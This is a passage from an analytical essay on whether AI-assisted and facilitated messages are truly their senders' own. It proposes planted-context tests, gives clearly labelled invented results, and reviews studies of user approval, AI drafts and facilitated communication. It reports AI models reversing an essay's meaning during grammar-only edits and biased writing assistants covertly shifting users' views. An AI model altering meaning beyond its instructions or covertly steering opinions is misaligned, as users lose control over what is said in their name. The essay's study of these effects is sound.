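Such a test could work as follows. Before each trial, the examiner shows Ruth a card that reads "Your dentist's appointment is on Thursday." The examiner has also planted a message among those stored on her device that says the appointment is on Tuesday. A conversation partner asks, "When are you going to the dentist?" and Ruth answers with the device in her usual way. Someone who has not seen the card then records whether the final message says Thursday, Tuesday or neither.

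The examiner should draw two different days at random for each trial, so that neither Ruth nor the language model has a basis for favoring one. The device must not pick up what is on the card, so its microphone and camera must be off while Ruth reads it. Ruth should know that the device may contain false information, but not in which trials. The device should also log what it suggested and what she selected, because the remedy needed if she selected a suggested "Tuesday" is different from the one needed if she selected "Thursday" and the device changed it.

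In the trials of KWickChat and SpeakFaster, the system's context came from the same conversation as the intended reply, so it normally helped. Frisch and colleagues propose several ways to evaluate AI-powered aids that would fit into a conflicting-context test, although none involves planting false context. They suggest having people copy phrases with rare words, or compose messages they expect the system to handle poorly. They would also set practical tasks, such as requesting something, and check whether the message achieved its purpose.

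They describe measuring a user's intent as a significant challenge. A copying task is easy to score, but people normally use a communication aid to express their own thoughts. When they compose freely, only they know what they meant to say. Giving Ruth a fact on a card to convey is a compromise, since the examiner knows the fact but Ruth chooses how to word it.

The same test would also work for a drafting assistant. An office worker learns from a card that six chairs arrived broken, but the number in the email thread is four. He tells the assistant to complain to the supplier, edits the draft as he normally would and sends it to the examiner. If he instead presses the "draft reply" button without instructions, the draft may leave the number blank but should not confidently complain about four chairs.

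### One table of invented results

The figures below are invented. Each row represents 20 trials with Ruth and one device.

| Condition | Ruth's fact | Context's fact | Neither, or no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction switched off | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Context agrees with the card | 20 (same fact) | 20 (same fact) | 0 |
| Context conflicts | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Context conflicts, another user's profile | 15 | 4 | 1 |
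| Context conflicts, different language model | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Context conflicts, Ruth's fact is unlikely | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Ruth enters nothing | 0 | 13 | 7 |

With prediction off, Ruth wrote 19 correct messages, which shows that she can read the card, remember it and spell the answer. The one incorrect message was presumably a slip. None of the messages contained the planted fact, so she was not picking it up herself, for example from an old message on the screen. Without this row, nobody could tell whether later errors came from the prediction or from the task.

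When the context agrees with the card, all 20 messages are right. An evaluation limited to this condition would therefore give 100% accuracy, but it would show only that Ruth and the device can complete the task together.

When the context conflicts, Ruth's fact reaches the listener in 16 of the 20 trials, so the messages depend heavily on her. Three messages followed the device's context instead, and those are the ones to look up in the log. One message contained neither fact, which is no worse than her result without prediction. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate. Three errors are compatible with a true error rate from about 3% to 38%, so a manufacturer should run many more trials.

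Swapping in another user's profile tests the helper condition. Her fact then appears in 15 messages instead of 16, the context's fact appears in four instead of three, and one message still has neither. Differences this small could easily be chance. If her total had fallen to eight, the appearance of her fact would have depended heavily on her own profile. The scorer should also note additions, because a message can give the right day and still mention the other user's football club.

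Her total is still 16 with a different language model, and of the other messages, two carry the context's fact and two carry neither, so the result does not seem specific to one model. The comparison is worth repeating whenever the manufacturer updates the software, since Ruth may not know that anything has changed.

The device often fails on unlikely messages. Here the card says something like "Your dentist has moved to a boat", while the stored message gives an ordinary address. Ruth's fact survives in only seven of the 20 messages, and the stored message's fact replaces it in 11. The other two contain neither fact and may be failed attempts at an unfamiliar phrase. If unlikely facts were no harder than ordinary ones, a difference at least as large as that between three replacements and 11 would occur only about once in 50 such comparisons.

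When Ruth enters nothing, the device should state her fact only by a lucky guess, and it never does. A run of correct answers would have meant that the device had found out what was on the card, perhaps through its microphone. In seven trials, it correctly produced no message. In the other 13, it told her partner when and where she was seeing the dentist while she sat still. Requiring a deliberate selection before the device speaks would prevent this, whatever the language model suggests.

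These results would justify relying on the device for everyday arrangements, with the automatic replies switched off, but not relying on its predictions when Ruth reports something unexpected to a doctor. The row without prediction shows that she conveyed 19 out of 20 facts on her own, so she should not be blamed for the device's errors.

### Messages without an answer key

A device could pass in every condition and still get this Sunday's message wrong. Ruth will probably check the screen more carefully during a test than at the end of a long day. Her profile will also change, and the test covers only the kinds of fact the examiner thought to put on cards.

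Opinions are harder to test, because nobody can write on a card what Ruth thought of a film. The examiner could ask her to pretend she hated it when the stored messages suggest she loved it. If the device then says she hated it, it can at least convey an opinion that those messages make unlikely. But this does not show whether the praise it spoke for her last week was hers.

An examiner can still test the helper condition without knowing the right answer. The examiner asks Ruth about the same film on two days, with stored messages that suggest enjoyment on one day and boredom on the other. If Ruth's verdict changes with the messages, it may be coming from them. If it stays the same, it probably isn't, although a language model that produces favourable verdicts on every film would also give this result. The examiner should therefore include films that Ruth has criticised with prediction switched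 off, and check whether her verdicts are still critical with it on.

Even then, a changed verdict has more than one possible explanation. People change their minds, and someone who is asked twice may suspect that her first answer was unwelcome. The planted message might also remind Ruth of a dull ending she had forgotten, and so influence her opinion without replacing it. Someone who cannot communicate without prediction has no separate answer to compare, and a child who has not yet formed an opinion has none to compare from one day to the next.

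Frisch and colleagues suggest that users could review logs of their own conversations and rate how accurate the AI-assisted messages were and how much control they had kept. These ratings would cover opinions as well as facts, in conversations that mattered to the user. But the man with the implant rated each sentence moments after trying to say it, whereas Ruth, reviewing her log a week later, may recognise an opinion only because she has already heard her device say it.

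## Whether approving a draft makes it the user's message

Ruth can judge a message better just before she sends it than a week later. Most writing tools require this judgement, since they send nothing until the user presses a button. If approval (accepting or sending text that a helper proposed) were enough to make a message the user's own, few people who draft with AI would need a further test of authorship.

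### The case for approval

When a minister delivers a speech that a civil servant drafted, the policy in it is hers because she has read it and could have changed any line. By the same reasoning, a man who asks a chatbot for a letter to his landlord, reads the draft and sends it has adopted the letter. His approval seems to satisfy both conditions of the dependence test. If he had meant something else, he would have changed the draft, and if the chatbot had written something else, he would have changed that too.

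Another argument for treating an approved draft as the user's message is fairness. People sign contracts, petitions and greetings cards that others wrote, and they don't have to prove they meant the words. A rule that ignored approval would be hardest on people like Ruth, who spells at 2 words a minute and needs drafts more than most.

People endorse AI drafts even when they have an alternative. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 UK adults each considered three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They rated their agreement with each proposal, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these answers, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until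 it reflected their opinion. In 63% of cases, the writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own. They had already written their own, so they weren't just saving effort. In just over half of these cases, they said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better.

Approval shows authorship, however, only if the sender understands the draft, notices where it departs from what they meant, and can refuse or correct it without undue difficulty. The sender must also have had a view that the draft did not create.

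### Understanding what a draft conveys

A user who cannot read a draft, or who hears a long one only once, can agree to send it but can hardly approve its content. Even literate users may read what they meant into a draft, when a recipient who has only the text might not find that meaning there.

Röttger and colleagues asked 10,017 other people to rate the paragraphs without telling them who or what had written each one. The comparison left out AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. Readers of the AI versions were also more likely to think the writers were educated and had high incomes.

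A political paragraph conveys how strongly its writer holds an opinion, as well as what the opinion is. The writers had approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, even though they did not want AI to do this. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making them seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making them seem clearer.

Some of these differences may be improvements. A person who is sure of their opinion but writes hesitantly will seem less confident than they are, and a better paragraph would correct that. The writers who had seemed least confident when writing on their own gained about 18 points with AI, while those who had seemed most confident gained fewer than 3. This could happen either because AI helped hesitant writers express confidence they really had or because it gave everyone the same confident tone. To find out which, researchers would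 have to compare readers' impressions with how confident each writer said they were.

### Whether users notice a change

People can sincerely defend a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). In some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as earrings that the person they had picked was not wearing. The researchers called this choice blindness.

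In a later experiment, reported in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people mark how far they agreed with a series of written moral statements. A trick page then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the marks in place. When the researchers asked participants to read the statements aloud and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal.

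Reading a statement aloud and explaining it is a more thorough check than most emails get. But these participants thought the answers were their own, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone who knows that a chatbot wrote the draft.

The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues knew this but still edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. For some of them, the warning was that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings did not reliably change how often people edited or preferred the AI paragraph.

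Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the possible distortion probably doesn't explain the writers' preference. But a writer who has been given a general warning that AI tends to exaggerate may still miss the exaggeration in a paragraph that reads well. A better test would be to highlight the sentences that readers found more extreme and ask the writer whether to keep them.

The writers may also have noticed the stronger tone and accepted it because they liked other qualities of the AI paragraph. In another follow-up, the researchers generated several AI paragraphs each time and automatically selected the one likely to distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers preferred the AI paragraph less often (49% of cases, down from 59%). The selected paragraphs also made the writers seem less clear and less confident than the usual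 AI paragraphs did. Approval may therefore partly reflect how people want to sound, which can differ from what they meant to say.

People also cannot always say afterwards which parts of a message were theirs, so a sender may sincerely but wrongly claim to have written it. For *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people develop ideas with and without a chatbot. A week later, the participants were worse at identifying the source of ideas and texts if AI had been involved. They did worst when the idea came from one source and the wording from the other, as usually happens when someone asks AI to write up their notes.

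### Edits that alter the meaning

How much a user needs to notice depends on how much the AI changes. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with a chatbot they could use as much or as little as they liked. Of those 55, 28 had it generate little or none of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

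A language model then sorted the essays by whether they answered yes, no or neither. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. The heavy users also used about half as many pronouns, and their arguments relied more on statistics and expert opinion. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

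Participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write their essays, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-written essays failed to convey their users' actual opinions. To show that, they would have needed to record each person's opinion before the writing began, but the questionnaires they describe covered language models, creativity and writing preferences. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who did not would have kept the benefit of random assignment, though it would have diluted any effect of heavy use.

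Another part of the research avoids this problem by starting from finished human essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three language models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five kinds of instruction, from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. They then converted each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how much each revision had changed that meaning.

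The students' own revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions. The models moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, towards a region with no human essays. They did this even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar-only version had "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A student checking only the punctuation could easily have missed these changes.

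The numerical measure responds to wording as well as meaning, so it can shift a lot even when the argument stays the same. The expert comments might also have prompted changes beyond grammar, although the models changed the essays even more without them. All three models were small versions, and better ones may follow a grammar-only instruction more faithfully. The students never saw the AI versions, so the experiment shows what kind of changes a user has to catch, but not how many they would catch.

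People might check more carefully when their reputation is at stake. Abdulhai and colleagues examined this using reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. The conference forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI and let senior colleagues see reviewers' names, but detection software still classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. For about 9,000 papers, the researchers compared one such review with one written by a person. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, and commented less on a paper's clarity and more on whether others could reproduce its results.

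Reviewers who submitted the AI text under their own names had approved it in the ordinary sense. But the two reviews of each paper came from different people, and someone who has AI write a review may also be a more lenient or less interested reader. So the differences in score and emphasis cannot show what those reviewers would have written themselves.

### The cost of refusing

Someone may notice that a draft is wrong and send it anyway because correcting it takes too long. Weinberg and colleagues point out that for people who type slowly, accepting a suggestion may be quick, but rejecting or editing it often takes disproportionate effort.

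A user's approval of a draft is evidence only about the parts she would have taken the trouble to correct. Suppose Ruth's brother invites her to lunch and her device drafts "Sorry, I can't make it, I've got a lot on," when she is really just tired. She can send the draft with one selection, which takes her about six seconds, whereas replacing the excuse would take about a minute. If she sends it, her approval is good evidence that she isn't coming, because she would have spent the minute to correct that. It is weak evidence that she is busy, because she may not have thought the excuse worth a minute to correct.

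Time matters even more in a fast conversation, which is why some AAC users have given up some control to make a joke on time. Weinberg and colleagues explain that such jokes also show that the user is present and following the conversation. If that is mainly what the user wants to show, an AI-written joke can do it well, and the user has given up little. The same compromise would be much more serious in a conversation with a doctor.

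The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues could easily refuse the AI version, since each had a finished paragraph of their own. They still chose the AI version most of the time. Making a draft easier to refuse therefore removes one reason to accept a bad one, but it won't make people check the draft more carefully.

### Views that come from the draft

Approval is also weaker evidence if the user had no view until the draft supplied one. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, they were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. In a survey afterwards,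 their stated opinions had also moved towards the assistant's.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The assistant offered one-sided completions as participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than a plain list of the same arguments did.

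In the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations". *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that researchers still know little about how the new ideas enter a person's writing. The ideas had an effect even on participants who accepted none of the suggested words. A log of accepted suggestions would have recorded these participants as writing entirely on their own.

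Covert influence can also be very weak. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

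These results are compatible. Williams-Ceci's participants saw suggestions while writing an argument about the issue and gave their opinions soon afterwards. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued for its position only when the policy came up. The tiny effect in that experiment is a good reason to doubt that hidden bias in AI systems steadily converts people. But a brief shift in opinion is enough to affect approval, because people usually approve a draft within minutes of reading it.

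A view that came from a suggestion can still belong to the user. When Ruth's device suggested inviting the family to her place, she liked the idea and made it her own. It is harder to call a view the user's own when they would have approved the opposite suggestion just as readily. A shift of half a point would not lead most people to do that, but it could decide the answer of someone near the middle of the scale. That person's approval would be better evidence of which assistant they had used than of what they thought.

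### Signing without a feeling of ownership

Putting one's name on a text is a public way of approving it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to publish four postcards online from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one themselves, edited an AI version of another, chose a third from three AI versions, and were given an AI-written fourth that they couldn't edit. They mostly felt that the three AI-written texts should belong to the AI. But in the author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI on any one of these postcards, and most of the others put their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

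Training the model on a participant's own writing did not detectably change their sense of ownership. Some participants defended not naming the AI on the grounds that the user had approved the text. One thought it should be fine if the user reviewed the text before sending it. But participants signed even when they were given a finished postcard whose content they had not influenced, so their signatures could not show that the content depended on them.

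The design of the form also affected the signatures. In a second experiment, 96 people received an AI-written postcard and chose its authors from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 credited the AI. When the researchers presented a similar postcard as the work of a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 credited a human writer. Many people in the first experiment had probably not thought to enter a program as an author. A postcard is also an easy case, since people sign printed cards to show who sent them, and these postcards did not describe a real trip.

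### Messages that people regretted

Real messages to partners and relatives are a harder test. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In some, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote complete messages, including the emojis, and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users answered "perfect" or "I'll send this" and came back for the next one.

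The researchers grouped together about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on to romantic interests, former partners or family members. Many of these users regretted it. The researchers' summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The messages often led to arguments, rejection or blocking.

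Across the whole sample, signs that users had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound because they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. The figure is a share of all conversations, including those about code, so it does not show how often people regret an AI-drafted personal message, and the researchers did not count the messages that users were glad they sent.

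Regret does not prove that a message wasn't the sender's own. People regret messages they wrote without help, especially when the reply is unkind, and "it wasn't me" can be an excuse. Some of these users may have meant every word when they pressed "send". But others said they ignored a doubt at the time, and if they remembered this correctly, they approved something they did not quite mean.

User ratings show a similar gap between first and later reactions. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those in which users handed over significant personal decisions or actions were rated positively more often than average. Conversations in which users had visibly acted against their values, often with signs of regret, were rated positively much less often than average. An immediate "perfect" is therefore weak evidence that the user will still recognise the message as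 their own the next day.

### When approval is good evidence

A user's approval of a draft, like a child's yes to a partner's guess, is good evidence of what they mean only if they would probably have rejected a wrong draft. Suppose 80% of a system's drafts match what the user means, and the user sends 95% of those but also 60% of the wrong ones. A draft they send is then right about 86% of the time, not much better than the 80% for unchecked drafts. If they send only 10% of the wrong ones, the figure is about 97%.

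An examiner could measure this by adapting the choice blindness experiments. The user would write down what they wanted to say before seeing any drafts. With the user's consent, the examiner would mix altered drafts with genuine ones and count how many of the altered ones the user approved. Some alterations should be small but important, such as a missing "not" or "perhaps", and others should strengthen an opinion without reversing it. The user should work at their normal speed and on their usual device, because a person who catches every error in a quiet room may miss half of them while someone is waiting for an answer.

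Whether a user had the message in mind before seeing the draft matters as much as how carefully they check it. If Ruth enters "not Sunday tired" and then approves "I can't come on Sunday because I'm tired", her keywords show that she already had the refusal and the reason in mind. She can check a sentence of that length at a glance. If she had picked the same sentence from a menu, her choice would be weaker evidence that she was tired.

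The man writing to his landlord can do the same. If he tells the chatbot that the boiler has been broken for two weeks and he wants it repaired by Friday, then checks that the draft says both, the complaint and the deadline are his. Suppose the chatbot adds a threat to withhold the rent, and he sends the letter after a quick skim. He is responsible for the threat, but his approval is poor evidence that he meant to make it. The landlord could learn more by phoning to ask what he plans to do if the boiler still isn't fixed by Friday.

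## Who should have to prove authorship, and when

The landlord can phone his tenant without offending anyone, but asking disabled people to prove that their words are their own is a much bigger demand. Believing a message risks false credit (treating words as a person's own when they are not), while doubting it risks false dismissal (disregarding words that really are theirs).

### Harm from false credit and false dismissal

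Betsy Wheaton's facilitator unknowingly typed messages accusing Betsy's father and brother of sexual abuse, according to the Oman Observer. Wrongly attributing the messages to Betsy harmed her father and brother. It also harmed Betsy, who lost her home for a time over accusations she had not made and could not withdraw.

Wrongly crediting a disabled person with a message can also leave them unprotected. Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey, used facilitated communication (FC) with a man who had cerebral palsy and did not speak. She came to believe that he loved her and had typed his consent to sex, but she had supported his typing herself while hoping he would say yes. A jury convicted her of aggravated sexual assault in 2015. An appeal court ordered a new trial because the judge had excluded evidence about the man's ability to communicate, and in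 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

Doctors falsely dismissed Rob's protests about his catheter as a result of brain damage, and he spent three days in pain. Alyssa Hillary Zisk, co-author of the AssistiveWare paper on AI, writes that people already doubt whether AAC users' words are their own. AI gives them a new reason for doubt. Weinberg's friend kept wondering whether Weinberg or the AI was talking, although Weinberg had written about 98% of the words himself. Someone in his position cannot easily answer the suspicion, because the answer comes from the same device.

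### The same doubt and two decisions

Suppose Tom, who does not speak, spells on a letterboard that his sister holds. In the 20-trial test with four pictures, he gets 9 right, one short of the pass mark. Someone who contributed nothing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Based on this and everything else she knows about Tom, the examiner puts the chance that his messages are his own at 70%.

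Whether to act on a message depends on this probability, p, and on the harm each error would do. If F is the harm of false credit and D the harm of false dismissal, acting on the message has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and disregarding it has an expected harm of p × D. Acting is therefore better when

p > F ÷ (F + D)

Tom spells out that he enjoyed a film. If the words are his sister's, treating them as his does little harm, so let F be 1. Ignoring him when he is trying to chat would be worse, so let D be 4. Acting on the message is better if p is above 20%, and his friends should carry on the conversation.

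Then a surgeon asks whether he agrees to a non-urgent knee operation, and he spells "yes". Operating on a man who has not agreed would be a grave wrong, so let F be 100. Disregarding a real yes would delay the operation by a few weeks, so let D be 10. The surgeon now needs p to be above 91%, so 70% is not enough. She should postpone the operation and look for another way to ask him.

If Tom had spelled "no", the two harms would be swapped, and the surgeon would need only 9% confidence that the message was his to justify postponing. The surgeon could therefore postpone the operation because of a refusal, even if the same evidence of authorship would be too weak to rely on for consent.

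These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. Tom's own view of the harms should count most, but he may have no reliable way to give it. People can often act on a message without accepting all of it. If Tom spells that his stomach hurts, a doctor can examine him. If he spells that someone has abused him, Elleseff advises following reporting and protection laws while looking for other evidence, and not relying on the spelled message alone to decide what happened.

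### The presumption of competence

Presuming competence means assuming, until there is good evidence otherwise, that a person who cannot speak can understand and has something to say. In 1984 the educational researcher Anne Donnellan proposed a related rule, the "least dangerous assumption". When the evidence is inconclusive, teachers should assume whatever would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong. Trying to teach a girl to read when she cannot learn takes some of her time, but she loses much more if she could have learned and the school never tried.

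Elizabeth Vosseller, who founded Spelling to Communicate, defends the presumption by pointing out that people used to dismiss deaf people as cognitively impaired. CommunicationFIRST, a US advocacy organisation, includes it among its principles for allies of AAC users in *Advancing the Rights-Based Inclusion of People Who Need and Use AAC* (Autism Spectrum News, 2026). Sceptics say it is dangerous to believe in spelling. Strauss (2026) replies in *Why Wouldn't You Try It?*, a post on the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's website, that it is dangerous not to.

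Elleseff is right that "presuming competence does not mean presuming authorship", because a competent person may still not have written a particular message. The Finnish girl who described a teddy bear eating honey could write, but what she typed with a facilitator was meaningless. Presuming competence also makes it more serious to credit people with messages they didn't write, since people with a lot to say lose more when someone else speaks for them.

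However, the distinction can be hard to maintain in practice. If a student has only ever spelled with a helper, those messages may be the main reason anyone thinks the student is competent. A school that rejects them and offers nothing else is presuming competence in name only. Elleseff therefore advises families not to remove all communication supports abruptly and to ask for a full AAC assessment. Teachers can also teach the student to read and discuss age-appropriate subjects without having to believe a spelled message.

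The presumption is a rule for acting under uncertainty, but some people treat it as an established fact about every nonspeaking person. In an article reprinted by the Oman Observer, Amy Lutz, a historian of medicine whose son speaks very little, told the reporter that the idea of an "intact mind" has an "enormous seduction" for parents. Under Donnellan's rule, it is reasonable to try a method because a child might be able to learn, but the rule would not justify surgery based on a spelled "yes".

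### What professional bodies and promoters want

In August 2026, ASHA restated its position in a letter to a federal committee, *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028*. It wrote that research has not shown that messages produced through FC, the Rapid Prompting Method or similar methods can be reliably attributed to the disabled person. It does support letterboards and typing, especially when the person receives reading and writing lessons and a proper assessment, and when someone can clearly verify authorship. For medical decisions, it wants safeguards against conflicts of interest and clear verification that the message reflects the patient's intent.

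The letter also says that controlled research on "facilitator-dependent techniques" has already failed to demonstrate authorship. That is true of FC, but researchers have hardly tested assisted spelling in this way.

The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication adopted its position on FC in 2014, after its committee reviewed the research. Under that position, the society does not support FC as a valid form of AAC or as a valid way to communicate important life decisions.

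Organisations that promote assisted spelling put access first. Elizabeth Bonker, a nonspeaking autistic woman, runs one of them, Communication 4 ALL. In an interview with Allen (2026) for *MAHA's treatments for autism*, she typed, "All nonspeakers above the age of 5 should be given the opportunity," while her mother held the keyboard. She wants government agencies to pay for the training. In a campaign on the website VoterVoice, the Autism Action Network argues that disabled people should have the right to choose their own method.

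ASHA agrees that nobody should have to wait for research before getting a communication aid, and that personal preference matters. But someone may express a preference for a method only through that method, so if the helper is supplying the messages, the preference comes from the helper too.

A US court case raises this problem. Alex Le Pape, a student in Pennsylvania, wanted to use a letterboard throughout the school day, and his school district refused. The lawyer Nicole Reimann, writing in the same magazine issue as Prizant, reports that an appeals court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the district had broken disability law by offering him no effective alternative. That evidence included Le Pape's testimony that the board worked for him. If he testified using a board that someone else held, his testimony could not settle whether his messages were his own. But a jury could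 also hear the results of an authorship test. The court was right to ask what the school had offered him instead of the board.

### A bestseller, a federal committee and a New York bill

Woody Brown's book *Upward Bound* became a New York Times bestseller in April 2026. Brown is a nonspeaking autistic man who trained with Soma Mukhopadhyay and communicates on a letterboard that his mother holds. The Transmitter describes the book as "purportedly written" by him.

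No one can tell who wrote the book from its sales or quality. Readers who enjoyed it would lose little if Brown turned out not to have written it, but Brown has more at stake. If he wrote it, the doubters are denying him credit for a remarkable achievement. If he did not, the public is attributing someone else's thoughts to him, and he may be unable to object. His publisher could describe in detail how he and his mother produced the text, as Preece, Sullivan and their co-authors did for their paper. Brown could also choose to answer questions about something his mother had not seen.

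The federal committee ASHA wrote to is the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which advises the US government on autism research and services. In January 2026 the US health department announced 21 new members, including Bonker, another nonspeaking adult named Caden Larson, and Krystal Higgins, a certified practitioner of Spelling to Communicate. The Autism Society (2026), a US advocacy organisation, welcomed the inclusion of nonspeaking autistic people. *A Federal Autism Committee uses coded language to call for FC*, an essay on a website critical of FC, counts nearly a third of the public members as heavily invested in FC or assisted spelling.

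A committee on autism that had no nonspeaking members would leave out people its decisions affect. But if a helper is supplying a member's contributions, the helper is serving in the member's place. The committee could reduce this risk by asking members who use a helper to answer some questions that the helper has not heard.

In a draft plan published in July, the committee proposed that "nonspeakers should not be categorically barred from using an AAC method" in public programmes, including methods that involve a communication partner. It also warned against treating a lack of controlled studies as proof that a method does not work. ASHA objected that schools and states could then no longer keep policies against FC, and that hospitals might have to accept a facilitator as they would a sign language interpreter. An interpreter's accuracy is easier to check, because a second interpreter can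 watch the same signs.

The committee approved its plan soon after the consultation closed. Allred (2026), in *While the IACC Strategic Plan Passed, Our Community Remains Deeply Concerned*, reports that about 4,100 pages of public comments, nearly half the total, reached members only the day before the meeting. Several members relied on AI summaries. A disabled person's comment could therefore influence those members only if the summary kept its point.

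New York's legislators have had trouble deciding what a right to communicate should cover. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7363C* (2025) gives the successive versions of a proposed Communication Bill of Rights. The first version would have protected "facilitated and supported communication methods". The second excluded facilitated communication "and all its forms", including holding a letterboard while someone points. The version that the Assembly passed protects "any communication supports that meet their needs".

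The Senate's version had the same broad wording in June 2025, but senators changed it on 23 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07792* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7792B* (2025) would now protect the right to communicate "autonomously" with "validated" supports, meaning methods with evidence that they lead to autonomous communication. This version remained in committee.

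The Assembly's wording is broad enough to cover a device that replies without any input from its user. The Senate's wording would probably exclude that device, but its test is whether a method has been validated, which can be too broad. Eye-controlled typing may be well supported by evidence while an automatic reply feature on the same screen is not. A person who passed a careful test with a letterboard might also lose protection because the method had failed for other people. A better law would protect access to any method for learning and everyday conversation, and require evidence about the particular person and system before anyone relied on a message for a major decision.

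### Safeguards for AI-assisted messages

People who want to check an AI-assisted message have several options, which provide different evidence and make different demands on the user.

| Safeguard | What it can establish | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Log of keystrokes and suggestions | Which words the user entered and which the system supplied | A record of private conversations |
| Label on generated text | That AI supplied some of the wording | Suspicion, even of messages the user wrote |
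| Later review of one's own log | Which messages the user now accepts or rejects | Time and the effort of remembering |
| Confirmation through an independent channel | Whether the user agrees with a particular point now | Usually a minute or two for each message |
| Periodic blinded check | Whether messages depend on the user under test conditions | A test session, which some users find insulting |

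A log shows where text came from, but not what the user meant. If Ruth's log records that she selected "busy" from a menu, she may have been busy, she may have been tired and settled for the nearest word, or her eyes may have slipped. Even a log showing that the user typed every letter can mislead, since a keystroke log of Betsy Wheaton's sessions would have recorded her finger pressing the keys.

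Logs are better at ruling out authorship than at confirming it. If the device played "Yes, see you there!" before Ruth had entered anything, the reply was not hers. A log can also help identify which messages are worth asking her about.

A label gives the recipient some of this information, but a crude one can do harm. If Ruth enters "not Sunday tired" and the device writes the sentence, the label "AI-generated" is accurate about the wording but misleading about the content. Showing her brother the three words she entered would be more useful. Users need labels too, because companies sometimes add AI features without clearly telling them, as AssistiveWare points out.

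Without such information, people have to judge from the text. Closing the Gap (2026), which runs a conference on assistive technology, advertised a training session that would teach clinicians to distinguish "AI supported authorship" from facilitator influence in sample messages. Clinicians may well notice vocabulary that a user has never used. But the same sentence can come from a user, a facilitator or a language model, so clinicians also need to know how it was produced.

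Reviewing her own log would help Ruth notice gradual changes, such as a device making her sound more cheerful than she is. It is less useful for a single important message, because others may have acted on the message before she reads the log.

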